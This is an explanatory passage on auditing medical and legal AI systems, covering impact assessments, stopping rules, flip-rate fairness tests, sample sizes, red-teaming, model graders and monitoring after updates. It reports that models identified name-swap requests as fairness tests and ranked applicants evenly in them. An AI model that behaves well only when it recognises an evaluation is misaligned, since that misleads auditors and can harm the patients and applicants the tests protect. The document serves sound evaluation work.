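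People who rely on a chatbot also lose protections they may not know about. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with the model Claude about his case were not privileged, so prosecutors could use them. If he had asked a lawyer the same questions, they would normally have been confidential.

Banning chatbots from giving legal advice would also harm people. If a chatbot refuses to help, most of the people in Los Angeles who never respond to a debt claim are still unlikely to hire a lawyer. Licensing rules shield lawyers from competition as well as protecting the public from bad advice.

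The same debate is under way in medicine. Nonalgorithmic describes a model bill by the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would let states license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI without human supervision of each case. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and keep it if the AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state didn't decide within 90 days, the company would receive the provisional licence automatically. The physician named as the company's medical director would not automatically be professionally liable for the AI's output. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. The AMA instead favours authorising an AI system for a defined clinical function, which it distinguishes from a licence to practise medicine. Nonalgorithmic objects to the bill mainly over accountability, because a state can examine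 and discipline a doctor and ask for an explanation, whereas under the bill software would make the decision and the licence would bind only a company.

### Who would notice unequal service?

A fabricated citation is among the easiest AI errors to catch, because one search of a legal database shows whether a case exists, and the opponent has a strong reason to check. But the opposing lawyers in *Noland* apparently didn't notice the fabrications until the court raised them, so the court refused to award them their costs.

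Unequal service is much harder to detect. If a research tool finds weaker precedents for a tenant, the opponent has no reason to complain, and the judge may think the tenant had a weak case. To win a malpractice claim, the tenant would first have to suspect that better research was possible, and would then usually have to prove that it would have changed the outcome.

Patients have a somewhat better chance of discovering an error, because a missed heart attack eventually becomes apparent. But lawsuits are a poor way to find a pattern of errors. American malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the award, which depends partly on lost earnings, so they earn less from a low earner's claim. The uninsured patients whom setting 6 harmed may therefore be among the least likely to appear in an insurer's claims data.

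The professional rules don't fill the gap. Formal Opinion 512 warns that biased training data can lead to discriminatory results, but it doesn't require lawyers to compare results between clients. In medicine, the AMA opposed the federal proposal that led to the rule on discriminatory decision tools. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA later called the final provision "problematic" because it creates new liability for doctors. The AMA is right that an individual doctor can't audit an algorithm, but if doctors aren't required to look for discrimination, that duty must fall on someone who is able to do it.

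Who can detect a difference in error rates between groups depends largely on how many cases they have. Suppose a tool makes a serious error for 10% of one group and 15% of another. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 690 people in each group. A large hospital sees that many patients with chest pain and has their insurance status and later diagnoses on file. A law firm with 40 tenants among its clients has too few cases of its own to detect such a difference. The vendor of a legal research tool may serve thousands of firms, enough to find the pattern, but the duty of confidentiality restricts what those firms can tell it about their clients.

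## How controlled models are assessed before and during use

The hospital that chose setting 6 already had the figures that would have revealed the harm to uninsured patients, but it didn't break those figures down by insurance status because it hadn't planned to. In an assessment, a deployer decides in advance what it will measure and which results would make it switch the system off.

Most of the published guidance comes from medicine. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, patient groups and companies, jointly published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It covers topics from governance to staff training. According to *AI Governance in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson, it builds on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute.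 That framework is voluntary and asks organisations to set up governance, map risks, measure them and keep managing them. The Joint Commission and CHAI explain each recommendation but cite no study showing that hospitals that follow the guidance harm fewer patients, though there is better evidence for some of the individual tests.

### The impact assessment

EU law will require some deployers to write an impact assessment before they use a system, covering whom it may harm and how they will respond. Any other deployer can write one too. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes a template for justifying a use of AI and a matrix for assigning responsibilities. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for small clinics, recommends sorting systems by risk, checking them for bias on the clinic's own patients and setting clear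 criteria for retiring them.

For the chest-pain assistant, a short assessment might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Advising emergency doctors on whether an adult with chest pain needs cardiac tests, but not on who should be seen first |
| Affected groups | All adults with chest pain, especially those with short files, such as uninsured patients and recent immigrants |
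| Foreseeable harm | A missed heart attack because the file mentions no earlier trouble; a long wait when the assistant abstains at night |
| Owner | The head of the emergency department, by name, with authority to switch the assistant off |
| Condition for stopping | Seven or more misses in any batch of 25 uninsured patients who needed tests |

A committee that had filled in the rows on affected groups and foreseeable harm would have had a reason to look at short files before choosing a setting.

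The stopping condition needs a threshold, and the hospital can calculate in advance how well a given threshold will work. Suppose it stops using the assistant when a batch of 25 uninsured patients in need contains seven or more misses. If the assistant misses 15% of such patients, as it did at setting 0, about 7% of batches will reach the threshold by chance alone. If it misses 35%, as at setting 6, about 83% will. The rule therefore rarely stops the assistant without cause and usually catches the harmful setting. But a hospital with 100 such patients a year needs three months to fill a batch, and by then the assistant at setting 6 would have missed about nine of them. Because the rule takes effect only after harm has begun, the hospital also has to test the assistant before using it.

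CHAI's slides also describe a tool for rating a system's risk. The rating depends partly on how close the system is to patient care and whether an expert reviews its output. A system gets the lowest risk rating for human oversight if an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. The chest-pain assistant would get this rating because a doctor reads every recommendation, even if that doctor has four minutes per patient and nearly always agrees. A hospital that uses such a tool should therefore check how often its doctors overrule the system. CHAI (2026) released a third version of the tool in September.

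Few deployers publish their assessments. Stanford HEAL-AI has put several online, including one of a language model that predicts whether a patient could win an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay and then drafts the appeal letter. Publishing an assessment lets outsiders point out a group or a harm that the hospital overlooked.

### Testing the exact configuration

The next step is to test the system as people will use it, with the same model version, host, prompt, steering direction and strength, sampling settings and abstention threshold. A vendor's results for the model without the controller are weak evidence of how the controlled product will perform.

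The hospital should also run every test with the controller off, because otherwise it can't tell what the controller changed. In the invented hospital, this comparison would have shown that steering lowered the overall miss rate but widened the gap in miss rates between insured and uninsured patients from 5 to 28 percentage points. If a product combines steering with majority voting, testers need to run all four combinations of on and off to know which mechanism caused a change.

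A reasonable protocol has five parts, which testers run in each configuration:

1. Ask identical questions repeatedly, to measure the instability floor.
2. Change one personal detail, such as insurance status, and ask again.
3. Insert a neutral detail of about the same length, to find out whether the model reacts to any added text.
4. Change a fact that should alter the answer, such as a normal heart tracing to one that shows damage.
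5. Compare the answers with the correct ones, and report accuracy, abstention and the direction of errors for each group.

Testers can also change details in the file that should alter the answer, to catch a model that passes the other tests by ignoring the file. In law, they could move the dispute to a date after a statute was repealed, or replace a binding precedent with one from another state. Sun and colleagues propose that legal AI systems check whether each source applies, link every claim to the source that supports it, set rules for when to search again or hand the question to a person, and keep a record of evaluations and updates. They present these as design requirements that nobody has yet validated as a standard for deployment.

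An assessment should report false positives and false negatives separately for each group, because two groups can have equal accuracy even if one gets unnecessary tests and the other has missed heart attacks. It should also report how often the assistant declines to answer, because an assistant can lower its error rate for a group by refusing most of that group's questions.

### FairMedAgent's four steps

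Bellibatlu and colleagues, who measured the instability floors of clinical models, also released their test software, FairMedAgent, with a procedure for reporting flip rates. It has four steps:

1. Run each version of the cases several times, with nothing changed within a version. Mix the versions in random order and record the time of each run, so that a change in the hosted model doesn't look like an effect of race or insurance.
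2. Report the flip rate separately for each action, such as admission or intensive care.
3. Show each flip rate beside the floor for the same action, measured on both versions. Test whether the flips favour one group, and don't treat a flip rate within the floor as evidence of fairness.
4. State the sampling settings, and test at the settings that the deployed system uses.

Separate figures for each action matter because the main model's floor was eight times as high for one action as for another. The direction of the flips also matters because a small bias barely raises the flip rate. McNemar's exact test checks for a difference in direction. If insurance makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to favour either patient. With 25 flips, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 8 about 11% of the time. With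 only four flips, even a 4 to 0 split in either direction has a 12.5% probability, so a very small audit can't provide strong evidence of bias.

The floor also helps testers plan the size of an audit. If there is no bias and the model changes its answer in 8.7% of repeated pairs, it takes about 289 cases to produce 25 flips. For individual actions, the number of cases needed ranged from 140 to 1,125. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the target of 25 illustrative, and reaching it doesn't guarantee that the test will find a bias of a given size.

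FairMedAgent also includes control versions of each case. One repeats the original word for word, one adds a made-up attribute, and one adds a rare word. All versions of a case have the same slots for personal details and the same number of words, because in an earlier design the line about limited English had also changed the form of the text. The software keeps a prewritten list of medically defensible differences.

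Bellibatlu and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline for reporting medical studies of language models. In their view, TRIPOD-LLM and the NIST framework call for accountability and safety but don't yet provide the tools to measure how fairly clinical agents act. Their procedure fills part of that gap. Its mathematics is sound, and the measured floors show why testers need it. But they have not yet used it in a demographic audit large enough to detect a bias, so nobody knows how well it works in practice.

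### How many cases a fair comparison needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its assistant is wrong about 5% of insured patients and 7% of uninsured ones. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. By the usual formula, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

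The value 1.96 corresponds to the accepted risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to the desired chance of detection. The hospital would expect about 110 errors in one group and 154 in the other.

The test cases have to be independent. Asking a model about 220 patients ten times each gives 2,200 answers but only 220 independent cases, because the ten answers about each patient concern the same symptoms and the same file. Repetition measures the instability floor, which is how much the answers vary when the question stays the same, but it can't replace testing on a wider range of patients.

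If the hospital wants to measure missed diagnoses, it can count only patients who need tests. In the invented hospital, 20% of insured and 40% of uninsured patients with chest pain needed tests. The hospital would have to follow about 11,000 insured and 5,500 uninsured patients to find 2,200 in each group who needed tests. If it saw 100 such uninsured patients a year, finding 2,200 would take 22 years.

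Large differences are much easier to detect. By the same formula, detecting the difference between miss rates of 7% and 35%, as at setting 6, takes only about 30 patients in need per group. A small hospital can therefore identify a very harmful setting on its own, but it would have to pool its data with other hospitals to detect a gap of two percentage points.

The same reasoning applies to a lawyer who checks only a sample of contract summaries, as the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows. Checking 30 summaries might reveal that a tool often fails, but it would give almost no evidence about whether the tool serves tenants slightly worse than landlords.

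### What each kind of audit can detect

Deployers can choose between several methods of assessment, which find different problems.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which model does better on a fixed set of questions | Problems with the deployer's own prompt, files and users |
| Expert red-teaming | Severe failures under difficult conditions | How often they happen in ordinary use |
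| Trial-style audit | A drop in accuracy between testing and real use | Errors outside the sampled cases, and small gaps between groups |
| Query-efficient audit | An overall gap between groups, with few questions to the model | Anything that the labelled test cases don't contain |
| Model-based grader | Common errors in thousands of written answers | Errors that the grading model would make itself |

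**Benchmarks** cost little to run and make models comparable, but each covers only part of a task. Sun and colleagues note that accuracy, the relevance of retrieved texts, the faithfulness of citations and usefulness to professionals are separate properties. The benchmark LegalBench-RAG tests whether a system finds the right legal passages, but not what it writes about them, so a law firm that bought a tool for its high score could still get misleading memos.

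**Red-teaming** means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In the medical red-teaming study by Feier and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one of the 690 scenarios. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a lower average, 0.887, but never scored below 0.53. A buyer comparing only averages would have missed the complete failure. However, a lowest score can depend on a single answer, and another run might have gone better. The scenarios were also chosen to be difficult, so the share of failures doesn't predict how many real patients would get a bad answer.

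#### An audit modelled on a clinical trial

The best evidence that testing in real use matters comes from a cancer registry in British Columbia, which uses a language model to decide which pathology reports describe tumours that belong in its database. The model is a small classifier of an older type than today's chatbots, but testing in real use matters for chatbots too. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes how the registry checked the model.

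Experts classified a random sample of reports without knowing what the model had decided. The registry would accept the model only if its accuracy was within two percentage points of the experts'. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,506 reports to test this. In earlier tests, the model had been right about 98% of reports that belonged in the database and 90% of those that didn't. The audit found that these figures were 85% and 70% in real use.

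The developers had filled the training data with unusual cases, so it didn't resemble everyday reports. They had also tuned the model's thresholds to a validation set, a reserved part of the same data. The registry retrained a simpler model on a random sample of reports, and this model met the two-point limit in a second audit.

This audit was effective because the experts worked blind and the registry had set its limit beforehand. But the sample came only from reports that an older program had flagged as possible tumours, so the audit could not reveal tumours the program had missed. Gondara and colleagues also did not compare groups of patients, which would have required a large enough sample from each group.

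#### Asking fewer questions

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to measure a ranking gap between groups with as few questions to the model as possible. The gap is the difference between groups in how often the model scores a case that deserves a high score above one that doesn't. The method trains two small stand-in models that both match the answers collected so far, one with the largest gap those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then asks the original model about the cases on which the two stand-ins disagree most, which narrows the range of possible gaps.

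To estimate the gap to within 0.02, the method needed 144 questions for a hate speech detector, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling. For GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's professions from their biographies, the method needed 340 questions instead of 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, the reduction on the biographies was small, from 212 questions to 148.

This would help outside auditors who pay per question or have limited access more than it would help a hospital. The method needs a pool of cases already labeled with the correct answer and each person's group, and the two pools in the study had about 50,000 cases each. Labeling medical questions this way usually costs far more than getting the model's answers. Hartmann and colleagues haven't tested the method on medicine or law.

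#### Models that grade other models

A language model can grade thousands of answers in the time a doctor needs to grade a few. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used such graders. Across the 13 studies whose raw agreement rates they compared, the graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

A grader can agree with experts most of the time and still miss every dangerous answer. If experts rate 90% of answers safe, a grader that calls every answer safe will agree with them 90% of the time. The agreement rate also depends on which experts the grader is compared with. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

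Li and colleagues also write that graders tend to overrate fluent, confident writing, and that a grader from the same model family as the system it grades may miss the same errors. The first problem appeared in Feier and colleagues' study, where the automated grader gave too much credit to answers whose sympathetic tone hid a missing safety step, including some about chest pain.

Graders are useful for sorting answers, as long as people check their work. Feier and colleagues had clinicians review all high-risk cases, all disagreements and a random share of routine ones, which came to 10% of the answers. The random share is essential because a wrong but well-written answer may never be flagged.

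### When the test itself changes the result

The format of an audit's questions can also create or hide differences between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned hiring, lending and medical triage, and used names that signalled the applicants' race and gender. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants together.

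None of the planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction, but applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest effect of race or gender (0.049), though the difference between the two could be due to chance. The results therefore show that list order can matter about as much as a demographic detail, a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests.

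The models always gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and when asked about the purpose of such requests, they identified them as fairness tests. They also gave equal ranks when the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal ranks in such an obvious test are therefore weak evidence that a model would be fair in normal use.

The researchers also caught a mistake in their own check of reworded instructions. The two groups' applications differed in quality, which produced most of a 0.32-point gap that seemed to show the new wording had biased the models against Black applicants. The gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

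To check whether their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but could not distinguish the smaller result from zero. A hospital can run the same check by changing a known share of its assistant's recommendations for uninsured patients from "test" to "discharge" and seeing whether its analysis detects the change. If it doesn't, a finding of "no bias" from that analysis is very weak evidence that the assistant is unbiased.

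Vohra and Ravikiran recommend several question formats, a planted difference, and a check that the groups under comparison received the same cases. For a deployer, the format its product uses matters most. If a triage tool ranks everyone in the waiting room, a test that presents one patient at a time could miss the advantage of being listed first.

### From old files to live patients

CHAI's slides recommend following these tests with local validation on the deployer's own cases, then a silent evaluation, and then a small pilot. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask vendors, before buying, whether they would validate or tune the system on a sample that represents the hospital's patients.

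In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the people treating the patients don't see its answers. Staff later compare the answers with the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. This tests the system on real, untidy files without making anyone's care worse. If 30 uninsured patients in need are enough to reveal a gap as large as the one at setting 6, a hospital with 100 such patients a year could find it in about four months.

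A silent trial will still miss heart trouble in some patients whom neither the doctor nor the system thought needed tests, so the hospital has to follow up at least a sample of the patients it sent home. And because doctors don't see the advice, the trial can't show whether they would follow it too readily. CHAI's slides report no results from silent trials. The closest evidence that silent trials are worth the delay is the British Columbia audit, which found a large drop in accuracy on live data.

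A pilot can measure how doctors react to the assistant's advice. For a random half of the patients, the hospital could ask doctors to record their own decision before they see the advice. If doctors order tests for many more uninsured patients in that half than in the other, the assistant is influencing their decisions and the hospital needs to investigate. A law firm could have a lawyer research some questions before opening the tool, then compare the precedents the lawyer found with the tool's.

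### Monitoring, incidents and appeals

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals monitor a system more often the closer it is to decisions about patients and the more harm it could do. CTRC's *AI Toolkit Assessing and Mitigating Unintended Impact* (2025) also recommends that deployers regularly assess the effect on different groups of patients, and that patients and staff have a way to report problems, including inconsistent recommendations. For example, a doctor could report getting two different answers about the same patient, which an annual audit might miss.

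Hospitals already have systems for reporting mistakes, such as wrong doses. The Joint Commission and CHAI want them to record AI incidents in the same way, including unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update. They also recommend voluntary, confidential reports to an independent organisation, which can look for patterns across hospitals without identifying any of them. These reports could reveal, for example, that the same product misses patients with short files at many hospitals.

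Confidentiality may well produce more honest reports, but it does little for accountability. Harmed patients can't use a report that omits the hospital's name, and an organisation that only collects reports can't require anyone to explain a decision.

Patients also need a way to challenge a decision. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend telling patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care, but their guidance doesn't describe an appeal. If a hospital is about to send a woman home with chest tightness, a feedback form isn't enough. She needs to be told that the assistant advised against tests, and a second doctor has to assess her before she leaves, ideally without first seeing the assistant's answer. The hospital should then send the result to the assistant's named owner, since ten successful appeals by patients with short files would be a clear warning about how it handles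 such patients.

Litigants can already appeal, but they can't raise a model's error unless they know the judge used a model. A court's policy on generative AI, like those California requires, could require staff to record each use in the case file and inform the parties. A lawyer could then use the record to repeat the question with the parties' names swapped, much as the researchers did with the Default Assistant.

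### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it. A deployer should therefore repeat at least part of the assessment after changing the model version, the prompt, the steering direction or strength, the sampling settings or the abstention threshold. Even a small edit can matter. In experiments by Salem and colleagues, a new prompt pushed one model well above its error limit. A new clinic or a new group of clients is also a reason to test again, even if the software has not changed.

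A customer may not know when a hosted model changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 400 calls to one hosted model and got back 48 different "fingerprints", labels that identify the configuration behind an answer. Most of these differences were probably harmless, but the customer can't tell which ones matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend repeating their procedure whenever the hosted system may have changed. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals and vendors set up a way to communicate updates that call for an unplanned check. A hospital would benefit from including this arrangement in the contract.

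It can also do its own monitoring by asking the model the same 50 questions every week. Run-to-run stability makes changes easier to detect. If the model has always given identical answers, a single changed answer shows that something is different. If its instability floor is 8.7%, about four of the 50 answers will differ from last week's by chance, and a real change is much harder to spot. The weekly questions should include patients with short files and pairs that differ only in insurance status, because an update can harm one group without changing average accuracy.

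### Can small deployers afford it?

A community clinic could object that all this is designed for large hospitals. According to CHAI's own slides, such clinics have limited data systems, small compliance teams, little power to negotiate with vendors, and patients who are at higher risk from biased AI. Bellibatlu and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure requires paying for repeated calls, and that patients on Medicaid or with limited English are concentrated in the places least able to pay.

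Some of these checks take less work than they seem to. Measuring the floor on 16 cases, with ten runs per case and five calls per run, took 800 calls to the model. Testing the direction of flips in 289 cases, with one run of each version, would take 2,890 calls. The British Columbia registry gave its experts one minute per report, so its audit of 1,506 reports took about 25 hours. It split the audit into twelve monthly parts of about two hours each, which also let it detect any drop in accuracy early. Deciding whether a patient needed cardiac tests takes much longer than a minute, however, so a clinical audit of that size would take far more expert time.

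A shortage of patients is harder to overcome than a shortage of money. A clinic with 110 uninsured patients in need can't detect a difference between 5% and 7%, but 20 such clinics together could. CHAI recommends that clinics explore sharing services with their peers. CHAI (2026) quotes an official of a South Carolina association of health centres who considers its newer playbooks a scalable approach for such settings. Averaging results across 20 clinics can hide a problem at one of them, so each clinic should still look at its own worst cases.

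If the vendor tests whatever is the same for every customer, a small clinic could limit itself to an impact assessment, a test on a few dozen local cases, a named person responsible for the system, and a rule for when to stop using it. A clinic that can't do this much for a system that advises on chest pain isn't ready to use it. Going without it is a loss where doctors are scarce and the assistant might have helped. But the clinic could still use AI for tasks such as scheduling, where a mistake does less harm and lighter checks are enough.

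### Assessment as paperwork

A sceptic could also argue that hospitals will fill in the forms and change nothing. They have an incentive to do so. Baker Donelson notes that federal agencies and courts increasingly cite the NIST framework as evidence of responsible deployment, so a hospital may benefit from showing that it followed the framework, whatever its tests found.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that it covers a hospital's governance, safeguards and monitoring but doesn't validate individual AI products. A hospital could therefore earn the certificate with a committee, a policy and a dashboard, and still run its assistant at setting 6. Patients who saw the certificate might reasonably but wrongly think that somebody had tested the assistant.

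The British Columbia audit shows that assessment can lead to a model being replaced even after it has passed its tests and entered use. The registry had set in advance how far the model could fall short of its experts, so when the audit found 85% instead of 98%, the model had clearly failed and the registry replaced it.

An outsider can find out whether an assessment is a formality by asking the deployer which result would have led it to reject the system, and who had the authority to reject it. The committee that chose setting 6 could not have answered, because it had set no limit for any group of patients.
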